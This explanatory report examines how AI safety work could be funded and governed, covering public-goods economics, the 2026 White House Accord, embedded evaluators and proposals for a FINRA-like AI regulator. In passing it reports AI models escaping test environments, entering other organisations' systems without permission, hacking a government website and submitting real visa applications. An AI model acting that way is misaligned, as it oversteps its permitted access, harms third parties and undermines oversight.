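# Negotiated accords to fund and govern shared AI safety institutions

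## What these accords are and what they would pay for

An accord is a negotiated agreement that gives its parties stated duties, whether or not a court or arbitrator can enforce them. In AI safety, the parties are governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. They have to settle who pays for and who controls work that serves more than one developer, such as testing models, auditing companies, collecting accident reports and funding research.

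Several companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. All of these developers benefit if somebody catches a dangerous model early, because a disaster at one company would damage public trust in the others and probably lead to hasty laws for the whole industry. But no single company benefits enough to do this work for everyone, so they have a reason to bargain.

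A minor incident from 2026 shows what shared work among AI developers would look like. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts how Anthropic, while testing a model, asked it to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model went to the State Department's public website and submitted the real form instead. It submitted 20 unfinished visa applications this way during May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the incident itself. Other companies whose models fill in web forms would want to know about this failure before their own models repeated it. Yet in October 2026 the White House had only just put an official in charge of designing a process for reporting such incidents, and that process would send reports to federal officials, not to rival developers.

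### What the money would buy

Shared AI safety infrastructure means the institutions and tools that serve more than one developer. There are six main kinds, and each exists somewhere, if only as a plan:

- Test methods. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, checks whether a model could help someone carry out dangerous virology work. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Latest from the FMF*, reports supporting it; the forum is an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded.
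- Computing power for testing. The UK AI Security Institute, in *The Alignment Project*, offers researchers cloud computing and credits for using commercial models, so that they can run experiments beyond the usual reach of a university.
- Evaluators. The same institute tests the most powerful models before their release, and the British government pays for it, as The Straits Times noted in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.
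- Incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services runs a confidential channel for "critical safety incidents", which it describes on the page of its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.
- Safety research funds. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023 with over $10 million, pays for outside research, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.
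- Standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, lists its likely subjects: testing before release, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors.

A large company can write tests and buy computers on its own. If six companies each do so, the main losses are duplicated effort and results that nobody can compare.

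The other four are much harder to run inside one firm. A company sees only its own incidents, and a standard that binds one company is just that company's policy. Evaluation is less credible when a model's developer is also its main assessor, a problem Business Standard raised in *US AI accord*. Even research suffers when it is done only in-house. When OpenAI explained its donation to the Alignment Project, it acknowledged that outside teams can pursue ideas that do not fit any one organisation's roadmap, as Business Today reported in *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

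Setting up a reporting channel also does not guarantee that the reports will be shared. CalMatters (2025) found that the public cannot get California's individual incident reports through records requests, and even legislators may receive them with trade secrets blacked out. Other developers will have to rely on the report on incidents that the state starts producing in 2027.

### Why nobody wants to pay alone

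Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether an owner can exclude people. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this scheme to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A public good, such as a stable climate, does not run down with use, and no one can exclude others from it. A club good, such as a satellite network, does not run down either, but its owner can exclude people. Anyone can take fish from the open ocean, but every catch leaves fewer. A private good, such as an oil reserve, runs down with use, and its owner can exclude people.

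Shared AI safety infrastructure includes public, club and private goods. A published test method is a public good. An incident exchange for members only is a club good. An hour on a computing cluster, or a week of a skilled evaluator's time, is a private good, since nobody else can use it in the meantime. The difference matters for funding, because a club can charge a membership fee and exclude anyone who refuses to pay. Excluding developers from safety information is somewhat counterproductive, though, because an excluded developer may be the one that most needs to hear about a failure. The final product, a lower chance of catastrophe, is a public good regardless of who owns the tools.

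According to Blomquist and colleagues, the problem arises because the company that takes safety measures bears their costs, while the benefits spread to everyone. Each actor can therefore hold back and still benefit from the efforts of the rest, which is known as free riding.

An invented example shows the size of the temptation not to pay. Six firms can each pay 10 into a common testing fund. Each payment gives every firm a benefit of 3, whether or not it paid, for a total benefit of 18. If *k* firms pay, each payer gains 3*k* − 10 and each non-payer gains 3*k*.

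| Firms that pay | Gain to each payer | Gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 8 | (none left) |

A firm that pays spends 10 and gets back 3 from its own payment, whatever the others do, so it is always 7 better off staying out. A firm that pays alone loses 7. If all six pay, each gains 8, but a firm that stays out while the other five pay gains 15. If all six stay out for this reason, the fund gets nothing and each firm ends up with 0 instead of 8.

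The table also shows that the fund can survive with only four of the six firms paying. Those four come out ahead, but the two outsiders do far better, so every firm would rather be an outsider. Three payers would lose money, so each of the four may expect the other three to give up if it left. A firm that expects this has a reason to stay, because leaving would reduce its gain from 2 to nothing. A fifth or sixth payer has no such reason, because the others would carry on without it.

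Real companies do stay outside, though not always to save money. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. The fund is short by 10 whether a company stays out on principle or to avoid paying.

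There are two ways out of the trap in the example. One is to charge more than 7 to any firm that stays out, which makes paying the better choice for all six. A levy, meaning a compulsory payment set by a formula, removes the choice entirely. The other is to have a party whose own share of the benefit exceeds the cost, so that it pays whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states may sometimes be in this position, which economists call being a "privileged group". They also warn that some safety work advances what AI can do, or depends on advanced AI, so sharing it freely can spread dangerous capabilities, a risk the six-firm example leaves out.

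### How an accord differs from a pledge, a contract, a statute or a treaty

Journalists and politicians use these words loosely, but the kinds of agreement they describe differ in who signs, who can enforce the text, and what happens when a party leaves.

| Instrument | Who signs | Who can enforce it | What happens when a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | One organisation, about its own conduct | Nobody, though staff, customers and the press can complain | The organisation rewrites or drops it |
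| Contract | The parties to an exchange | A court, or a tribunal that the parties chose | The leaver owes whatever the contract or the court sets |
| Statute | No party; a legislature passes it | A government agency or prosecutor, through the courts | A company escapes only by giving up the regulated activity or moving out of the law's reach |
| Treaty | States | Other member states, sometimes through a body they set up | The state gives notice and goes; companies answer only to national law |
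| Accord | Two or more organisations, often of different kinds | Depends on the text: nobody, the other parties or an arbitrator | Depends on the text: often only embarrassment, with the rest left to fill the gap |

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy and removed a categorical commitment not to train models above certain capability thresholds without proven safeguards, citing competitive pressure. It needed nobody's agreement because no other party had signed the commitment. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) treats the revision as evidence against relying on self-governance.

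By contrast, companies cannot withdraw from California's frontier AI law. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties, as Brookings explains in *What is California's AI safety law*. Treaties are slower to take effect. The Council of Europe opened the first legally binding international AI treaty for signature in 2024, but Wallsten noted in March 2026 that it had still not entered into force.

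Accords range widely on the second test. The White House Accord, the voluntary commitments that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is at the weak end. The strongest accords have binding arbitration, in which a private tribunal settles disputes and courts enforce its decision. Such an accord is also a contract, so the rows of the table overlap. Governments can blur the categories further by treating voluntary commitments as mandatory. Within weeks of the signing, the White House's AI task force told companies that reporting and repairing security incidents was "not optional". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, called this a striking assertion of federal authority over a system the president had just endorsed as voluntary.

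### What each party brings

Governments bring legal power, since only they can fine a company, set a reporting deadline or impose a levy. But their commitments are unstable. Wallsten points out that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, lasted less than two years before the government dismantled and repurposed it.

Companies bring money and access to models. Access is scarcer, since no outsider can examine an unreleased model unless its developer allows it. The danger is capture, where companies steer the body that oversees them. Wallsten makes the milder complaint that industry-funded bodies drift towards whatever their members can all agree on.

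Researchers bring expertise, which governments often cannot hire fast enough. ETV Bharat reports that industry insiders doubt the current federal testing centre has the skills or funds to examine frontier models properly. Those insiders have an interest in a body of their own, so their claim warrants some caution. Universities are not a secure base for researchers either. Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on catastrophic risks, in 2024.

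Affected groups are people who bear an AI system's risks or costs without building or selling it, such as workers, consumers, patients and local communities. Civil society organisations usually speak for them. They bring consent and public trust, which have commercial value. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust one of the biggest barriers to adopting AI, as Computer Weekly reported in *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. But affected groups have the least bargaining power of the four parties, because they own no models, pass no laws, and have leverage only where somebody needs their consent.

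Wallsten argues that the four should not simply pool what they have. He thinks current efforts do not need better coordination, because nobody has yet worked out the concepts they would coordinate around; even "AI safety" means at least four different things to different communities. He would rather endow a small independent institute with an irrevocable gift, so that donors could not control the research. His objection is strong against common standards, which need agreed concepts, but weaker against incident reporting, because developers could learn from 20 stray visa applications without first agreeing on what safety is.

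### Whether any arrangement joins all four

None of the main AI funds and agreements of 2025 and 2026 combines all four kinds of party with common money and a shared institution. The Alignment Project comes closest. The UK AI Security Institute lists the project's backers, which include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, as well as OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropies. A board of experts, most of them academics, guides the research. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. No union, consumer organisation or patient group appears among the backers or advisers, and the money funds research, not auditing or incident reporting. The project may not last, because the institute has closed applications and thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

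The other candidates fall further short of being negotiated accords to fund and govern shared institutions. Companies and philanthropies pay for the AI Safety Fund, and the companies' own association has run it since its first manager closed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. The planned Standards Authority has three companies behind it and no government oversight. The White House Accord joins a government to six companies but creates no common auditor. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of public money and an offer from OpenAI and Anthropic of up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to UA.News, in *UK government announces £600 million to protect against AI threats*. Again, there is no reported role for affected groups. On 4 December 2026 King Charles III helped to unveil ten principles for responsible AI, which company,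 government and academic representatives had worked out in confidential talks. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) mentions no fund or institution.

The same party is missing from all six of these arrangements. The Partnership on AI, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and the consortium run by the US standards agency NIST would need the same check before anyone could conclude that the party is missing everywhere.

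People who agree that the shared work needs funding disagree about how to arrange it. Some favour a voluntary accord among the companies. Others want a supervised self-regulatory organisation, which is a private body that an industry pays for and that writes and enforces the industry's rules under a government agency that can overrule it. Others prefer binding contracts that affected groups can enforce, an international agreement with a common fund, or legislation instead of a negotiated accord. They also disagree about what makes an accord last, whether companies can pay without gaining control, who should represent affected groups where unions are weak, and how much inclusion slows an agreement.

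## The case for a voluntary accord among the companies

The White House Accord came out of an almost two-hour lunch that President Trump hosted for nearly two dozen technology executives. The leaders of six companies signed the one-page document. Its defenders think the country should govern AI safety roughly this way for now: the companies that build the models promise to control them, officials stay in contact with the companies, and Congress holds off on legislation.

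Trump had reasons to want a written agreement. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had committed a series of hacks, including one against an Australian government website. In a Quinnipiac University poll, more than seven in ten voters said they preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. Trump had previously dismissed doomsday fears about AI as "a hoax" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

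### Why its supporters prefer it

Trump has rejected calls for more regulation because he thinks it would hold the United States back in competition with Chinese developers, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. He would rather have the companies police themselves, and he called the accord "morally binding". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, treated that goal as largely met, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

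In a statement in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that safety does not conflict with innovation because it is how companies earn trust. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had been calling for slower development, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". He hopes it will lead to something stronger, whereas Sacks supports it in the hope that it will make further rules unnecessary.

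Much of the case for a voluntary accord is that regulators writing rules for frontier models by themselves would have to guess at a lot that developers already know. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, runs the federal follow-up to the accord. He has compared AI to finance, where the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission worked out models of risk with the industry, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. But the comparison doesn't much help the case for a purely voluntary accord, because both agencies can punish a firm that ignores them.

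A short text also has practical advantages. The six companies could sign the accord over lunch because it left most of the detail to later meetings. At those meetings they can change a standard as soon as a new model makes it obsolete, whereas Congress would have to amend a statute. If legislators wait until companies have tried several kinds of control, they can require the ones that worked. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, sees the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate. He pointed out in NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that innovation includes work on making models safer.

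### What the companies signed

The signatories were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces most of the accord's text. The accord opens with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. This was already Meta's position, which probably made it easier for Zuckerberg to sign. The accord then sets out four "layers of controls and audits". The White House announced dates for these layers on 3 December 2026, after a meeting with all six companies (CNA, 2026).

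| Layer | What each company promised | Date announced on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
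| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive reports from the teams and auditors and make sure that problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The first layer also includes a promise that models will not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine links this clause to disclosures from three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

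In the third layer, the auditor has to assess only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A developer could therefore pass with weak controls that worked as designed. A good auditor would presumably point out the weakness, but the text does not require this. The text also names only the board committee as a recipient of the auditor's reports, so a company could keep a bad audit private.

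It is unclear how firm the promises are. Eastland observed that the text lists what companies "should" do, which reads more like advice than a promise. Yet the signatories ended by saying they were all committed to these controls whether or not the law required them. They were vaguer about legislation, writing only that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into laws or regulations.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. It also questioned the accord's reach. The text refers to companies that deploy frontier models as well as those that train them. There are far more deployers than trainers, and the accord commits only the six companies that signed it.

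### What the accord leaves out

The accord provides for only one of the six kinds of shared AI safety infrastructure, standards, and even those depend on meetings with no published timetable. It creates no common fund or shared institution. As Business Standard pointed out, the text does not name an auditor or set a single testing method. The newsletter AI Central counted 308 words in the text and found no enforcement mechanism or consequences for a company that breaks its promises. No union, consumer group or other civil society organisation signed.

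The accord avoids the free-riding problem only because no company has to pay for anything shared. Each company buys its own controls and hires its own auditor. The accord provides nothing for a university team that needs computing power or a small developer that wants to hear about other companies' incidents.

### The federal task force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred term for AI. He presented it as a sequel to the accord, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Clayton leads it with three other senior officials, including Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The White House's initial releases gave the group no role in enforcing the accord.

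At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force set up a working group on implementing the accord, under Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* also reported that Clayton, on the question of enforcement, said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. But both agencies enforce existing law, and a company that hired no auditor would break its promise to Trump but not necessarily any law.

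The task force has 120 days to report to Trump. Its subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Sacks will lead a study of the technology's risks. The group's reported charter also raises the question of whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a requirement would go well beyond the accord, although the White House's account of the first meeting did not mention any discussion of new laws.

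Incident reporting has moved furthest. On 12 November Emil Michael, the defence official in charge of it, told the task force about progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The need is fairly obvious, since OpenAI and other companies had often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. If these standards work, they will be shared infrastructure that came out of the accord's aftermath. But government officials are building them, which does little to support the view that companies can manage on their own.

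### How earlier promises fared

President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in July and September 2023, and 16 companies eventually signed. They promised to test their systems' security internally and with outsiders, to make progress on sharing information, and to develop technology for detecting AI-generated content. The 2026 text is more specific about who inside a company should check what, but omits the promises on information sharing and detection.

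A year later MIT Technology Review examined what the companies had done, and FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* summarises the results. The magazine found some progress on cybersecurity, research into risks to society, watermarks for AI-generated content and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The companies had more to do on publicly reporting their systems' capabilities and on giving outsiders a way to report problems. They did better at work they could do in-house than at opening themselves to scrutiny, which is a bad sign for the accord's third layer because it depends on outsiders.

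Even the progress is hard to credit to the commitments. FedScoop cautioned that the companies may have had other reasons for doing this work. A developer that wants to sell software to banks, for example, needs good cybersecurity even without such commitments. The commitments may have helped with openness, since Google and Salesforce both published updates on how they were meeting them.

After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would stick to the commitments. Only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which does not mean they had dropped the commitments. But the companies had made their promises to a president who was about to leave, and his successor had no interest in holding them to those promises. The White House Accord has the same weakness, because Trump's signature is the only one on it from outside the industry.

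The commitments companies made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies from several countries agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among those that published frameworks. But Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to stop, and the other signatories had no way to prevent the change. The White House Accord contains no such promise, so no audit result, however bad, would oblige a company to stop training a model.

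### Auditing one company at a time

Since the accord names no common auditor, each company arranges its own audits. This practice predates the accord, and OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. It arranged outside assessments of GPT-5 that covered, among other things, the model's ability to deceive, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks.

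The newer arrangements give outsiders much more access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

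OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Both companies have therefore gone beyond the accord, which gives auditors no right to publish. The comparison to bank examiners is still too generous, because a bank does not choose its examiners or negotiate what they may look at, and the agency that sends them can order the bank to change its practices. METR's main power is to publish what it finds, so much depends on how narrow the redactions turn out to be.

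METR's presence at both companies makes it the closest thing the industry has to a common auditor, although no accord created that role. If it uses similar methods at both, readers may be able to compare the results. But this also means relying heavily on one nonprofit. METR can probably afford the work, since it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It also disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with inside access to two of the leading developers will attract more capable attackers than these.

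There is political risk too. Sacks has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". According to Eastland, administration officials have distrusted the groups best suited to do them, partly because many reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. The White House now wants every signatory to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but some of its own advisers may distrust the best-qualified candidates.

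### Whether the accord changes anything

Critics complain that the companies promised only what they were already doing. AI Central argued that every frontier developer already has safety teams, outside evaluations and some board oversight. NEPM wrote, more cautiously, that the companies were already taking some of the measures. The accord also looks weak next to the positions two of its signatories took earlier in September. Anthropic's Amodei had called for evaluators inside the companies and a slowdown in development, and OpenAI had dropped its opposition to safety bills in California.

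AI Central suspects that the line about later legislation is meant to favor the six companies. If Congress eventually copies the four layers into law, those companies will have written the rules and will already comply, while smaller developers will have to start from scratch. This is plausible, but it depends on Congress copying the text without exempting smaller firms. Other critics object to the whole approach. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

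The signatories' best reply is that a first step does not have to be impressive. Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the accord as a beginning, and a written promise is somewhat harder to abandon quietly than an informal practice. The White House has also announced several deadlines since AI Central complained in September that the accord had none.

The deadlines are easy to meet, though, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already work with outside evaluators. If the accord changes anything, it will probably do so at the companies that had done less before they signed, or through the minimum standards due on 31 January, if the companies publish them. The White House announced no deadline for completing the audits. There may also be no one to press a company that falls behind, because the task force began in mid-October with a 120-day term and will expire about two weeks after the last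 deadline unless Trump extends it.

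## The case for an industry-funded body under government supervision

Nobody can fine a company for breaking the White House Accord or make a seventh company sign it. A supervised self-regulatory organisation would solve both problems because its membership and rules are compulsory. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) points out that the United States already regulates stockbrokers, futures traders, the power grid and horse racing this way.

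For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, frontier AI looked likely to be the next field to get an industry-funded body under government supervision. Google had proposed one, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly helping to plan one, and chief executives who rarely agree had praised the idea.

### How such a body works

Most supporters have in mind the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US securities brokers. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) notes that FINRA is formally a Delaware nonprofit corporation. But most brokers cannot realistically do business without belonging to it, and the industry pays for its work. In the earlier example of six firms and a testing fund, compulsory membership would have the same effect as a levy, because no firm could stay out and leave the others to pay.

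FINRA writes rules for brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees it, can approve, edit or veto the rules, and approved rules bind every member with the force of law. FINRA inspects its members, investigates possible violations and punishes offenders, whom it can expel. Firms can appeal its decisions to the SEC and then to a federal court.

The board has 12 public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with any member firm, and 10 industry governors, who must have a current or recent tie to one.

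The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does a similar job for the power grid, under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The commission can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject, but according to Thomas it cannot impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate. The SEC, by contrast, can change the rules of the bodies it supervises. Thomas would give an AI supervisor both powers, so that it could demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the industry's proposal was poor. He thinks that without that threat, the industry would write one set of rules to satisfy the statute and then stop.

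NERC also has a committee of industry technical experts who can report new risks directly to its board. Thomas proposes a similar committee of safety officers from the AI developers. This would help with the reporting problem that Anthropic's stray visa applications exposed, since a safety officer could warn colleagues at rival companies within days.

### Why companies asked for a regulator

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, which blocked foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic temporarily disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* reports that both companies complained that the government had overreacted to the safety issues it had found. The government lifted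 both restrictions after informal negotiations. A standing body would at least have given the companies a known test to prepare for and a set way to appeal.

The White House had already tried to create a more regular process. A draft executive order would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, but Trump cancelled it in May after David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg urged him to at the last minute, as Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) recounts. The draft explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Sacks still feared that voluntary reviews might become mandatory, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump abandons FDA for AI proposal*.

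Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June. It set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that the order did not compel companies to share information about their latest models. The order also told the Treasury to create a clearinghouse, also voluntary, for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. In FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026), Senator Mark Warner called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Bessent replied that the only change was a shorter deadline for the clearinghouse.

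By the middle of the year, the government had a voluntary system that companies could ignore and emergency powers whose use they could not predict. Supporters of a standing body wanted something between the two.

They also doubt that an ordinary agency could do the work. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. Congress could in principle let an agency pay that much and exempt it from the usual rulemaking delays, but he notes that it has repeatedly given these freedoms to self-regulatory bodies and never to a direct regulator. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adds that the industry-funded body's staff could hold security clearances, which they would need to test models for dangerous uses in biology or cyberattacks.

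Thomas also argues that a private nonprofit would be less exposed to political control. After the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but he could not remove a nonprofit's board. Recent events at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing centre in the Commerce Department, show why this might matter. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the administration replaced its first choice to lead the centre because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned after about three months.

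### Four versions of the plan

Thomas first suggested a FINRA for AI in April. In June Google published its white paper, which proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization". Anthropic and OpenAI published their own frameworks the same month. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, set out a plan in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Three days later Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a proposal and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Thomas published his detailed design on 30 July.

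Google and Thomas would initially define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market exceed. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone with enough computing power can run or alter it.

| | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan, as reported | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
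| Membership threshold | 10²⁶ operations at first, then a capability test from the body or the standards agency NIST | Scores on benchmarks that the body chooses and updates | Not reported | 10²⁶ operations at first, then a capability test; the supervisor controls both |
| Board | Independent directors and industry representatives, in no stated ratio | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Not reported | Independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three |
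| Supervisor | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, among other options | Federal, but no agency named | SEC | A new agency in Commerce, built from CAISI |
| Enforcement | Yearly outside audits, with confidential reports to the body | Voluntary review up to 30 days before release; later, a compulsory test for the US market | Unclear | Inspections and compulsory tests, with appeals to the board, the supervisor and a court |
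| Foreign models | Mutual recognition of approvals between countries | Same test as US models | Not reported | Cloud hosts and resellers may offer only certified models; foreign firms get no vote |
| Open-weight models | No separate rules | Same test as closed models | Not reported | Only those on the supervisor's register |

Google's version is the mildest at the start. Until common standards exist, auditors would check only whether a company follows its own published safety framework, a weakness the White House Accord shares. The new body would at least see the audit reports, but they would be kept confidential from the public.

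The body Hassabis proposes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* goes further because it would test the models themselves. If the risks became serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. It could impose requirements only after its tests had proved effective, and he gives no date for that. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical reasons for starting with a voluntary system but told Kahn's readers that the plan needed a precise roadmap to compulsory rules.

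Thomas alone says explicitly that the tests should cover models a developer uses only in-house, which is a considerable advantage. In July OpenAI described an unreleased model that spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its closed test environment, then broke out to post a result on the software site GitHub. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent that.

Foreign models are the hardest part for all four. On the day of the Bloomberg report, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American systems. Thomas would stop American cloud companies from offering such a model until it passed the US tests. The original developer of an open-weight model has no reason to cooperate, so he would hold the company that deploys it responsible and require that company to attest that it had not weakened the safeguards. He admits that a determined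 individual could still get a blocked model. But businesses account for most use, and they are easier to regulate.

All of these plans also assume that somebody can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, which is harder than checking whether a broker kept a client's money separate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. It notes that models soon reach the top score on a benchmark, results come without error estimates, and a certificate goes out of date when a system changes. Hassabis proposes updating the tests about every quarter and keeping some of them secret, so that developers cannot train models to pass. That would help keep benchmarks current, but it would not establish what score is safe enough.

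The body would also become a prime target for spies, since it would have early access to every leading company's models. FINRA's experience doesn't help with this risk, because its inspections have never produced a national security secret.

### Whether it would go easy on its members

Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, who used to run its enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, though the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG may be inclined to find misconduct because it advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, but Bennett's complaint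 is harder to dismiss.

Thomas expects AI developers to be stricter with each other, because any rule burdens some companies more than others, so at least one rival should always want the body to enforce it. This is probably true of rules that affect companies unevenly, but it is less convincing for a rule that every developer dislikes, such as a long wait before release. Half a dozen companies could also quietly agree not to enforce such a rule much more easily than thousands of brokers could.

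Thomas's better safeguard is the supervisor, which could enforce the rules directly and punish the body for failing to enforce them. But he expects any supervisor to follow the party in power. Under a president who preferred "self-policing", a lenient body might have a lenient supervisor too.

The public majority on the board is supposed to prevent this leniency, but that majority is small. If FINRA's ten industry governors vote together, they need only one of the 12 public governors for a tie and two for a majority. The Council on Foreign Relations experts call the danger "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest change and the board gradually moves away from public priorities. This could happen without bribery if, for example, a governor hopes for a consulting job later.

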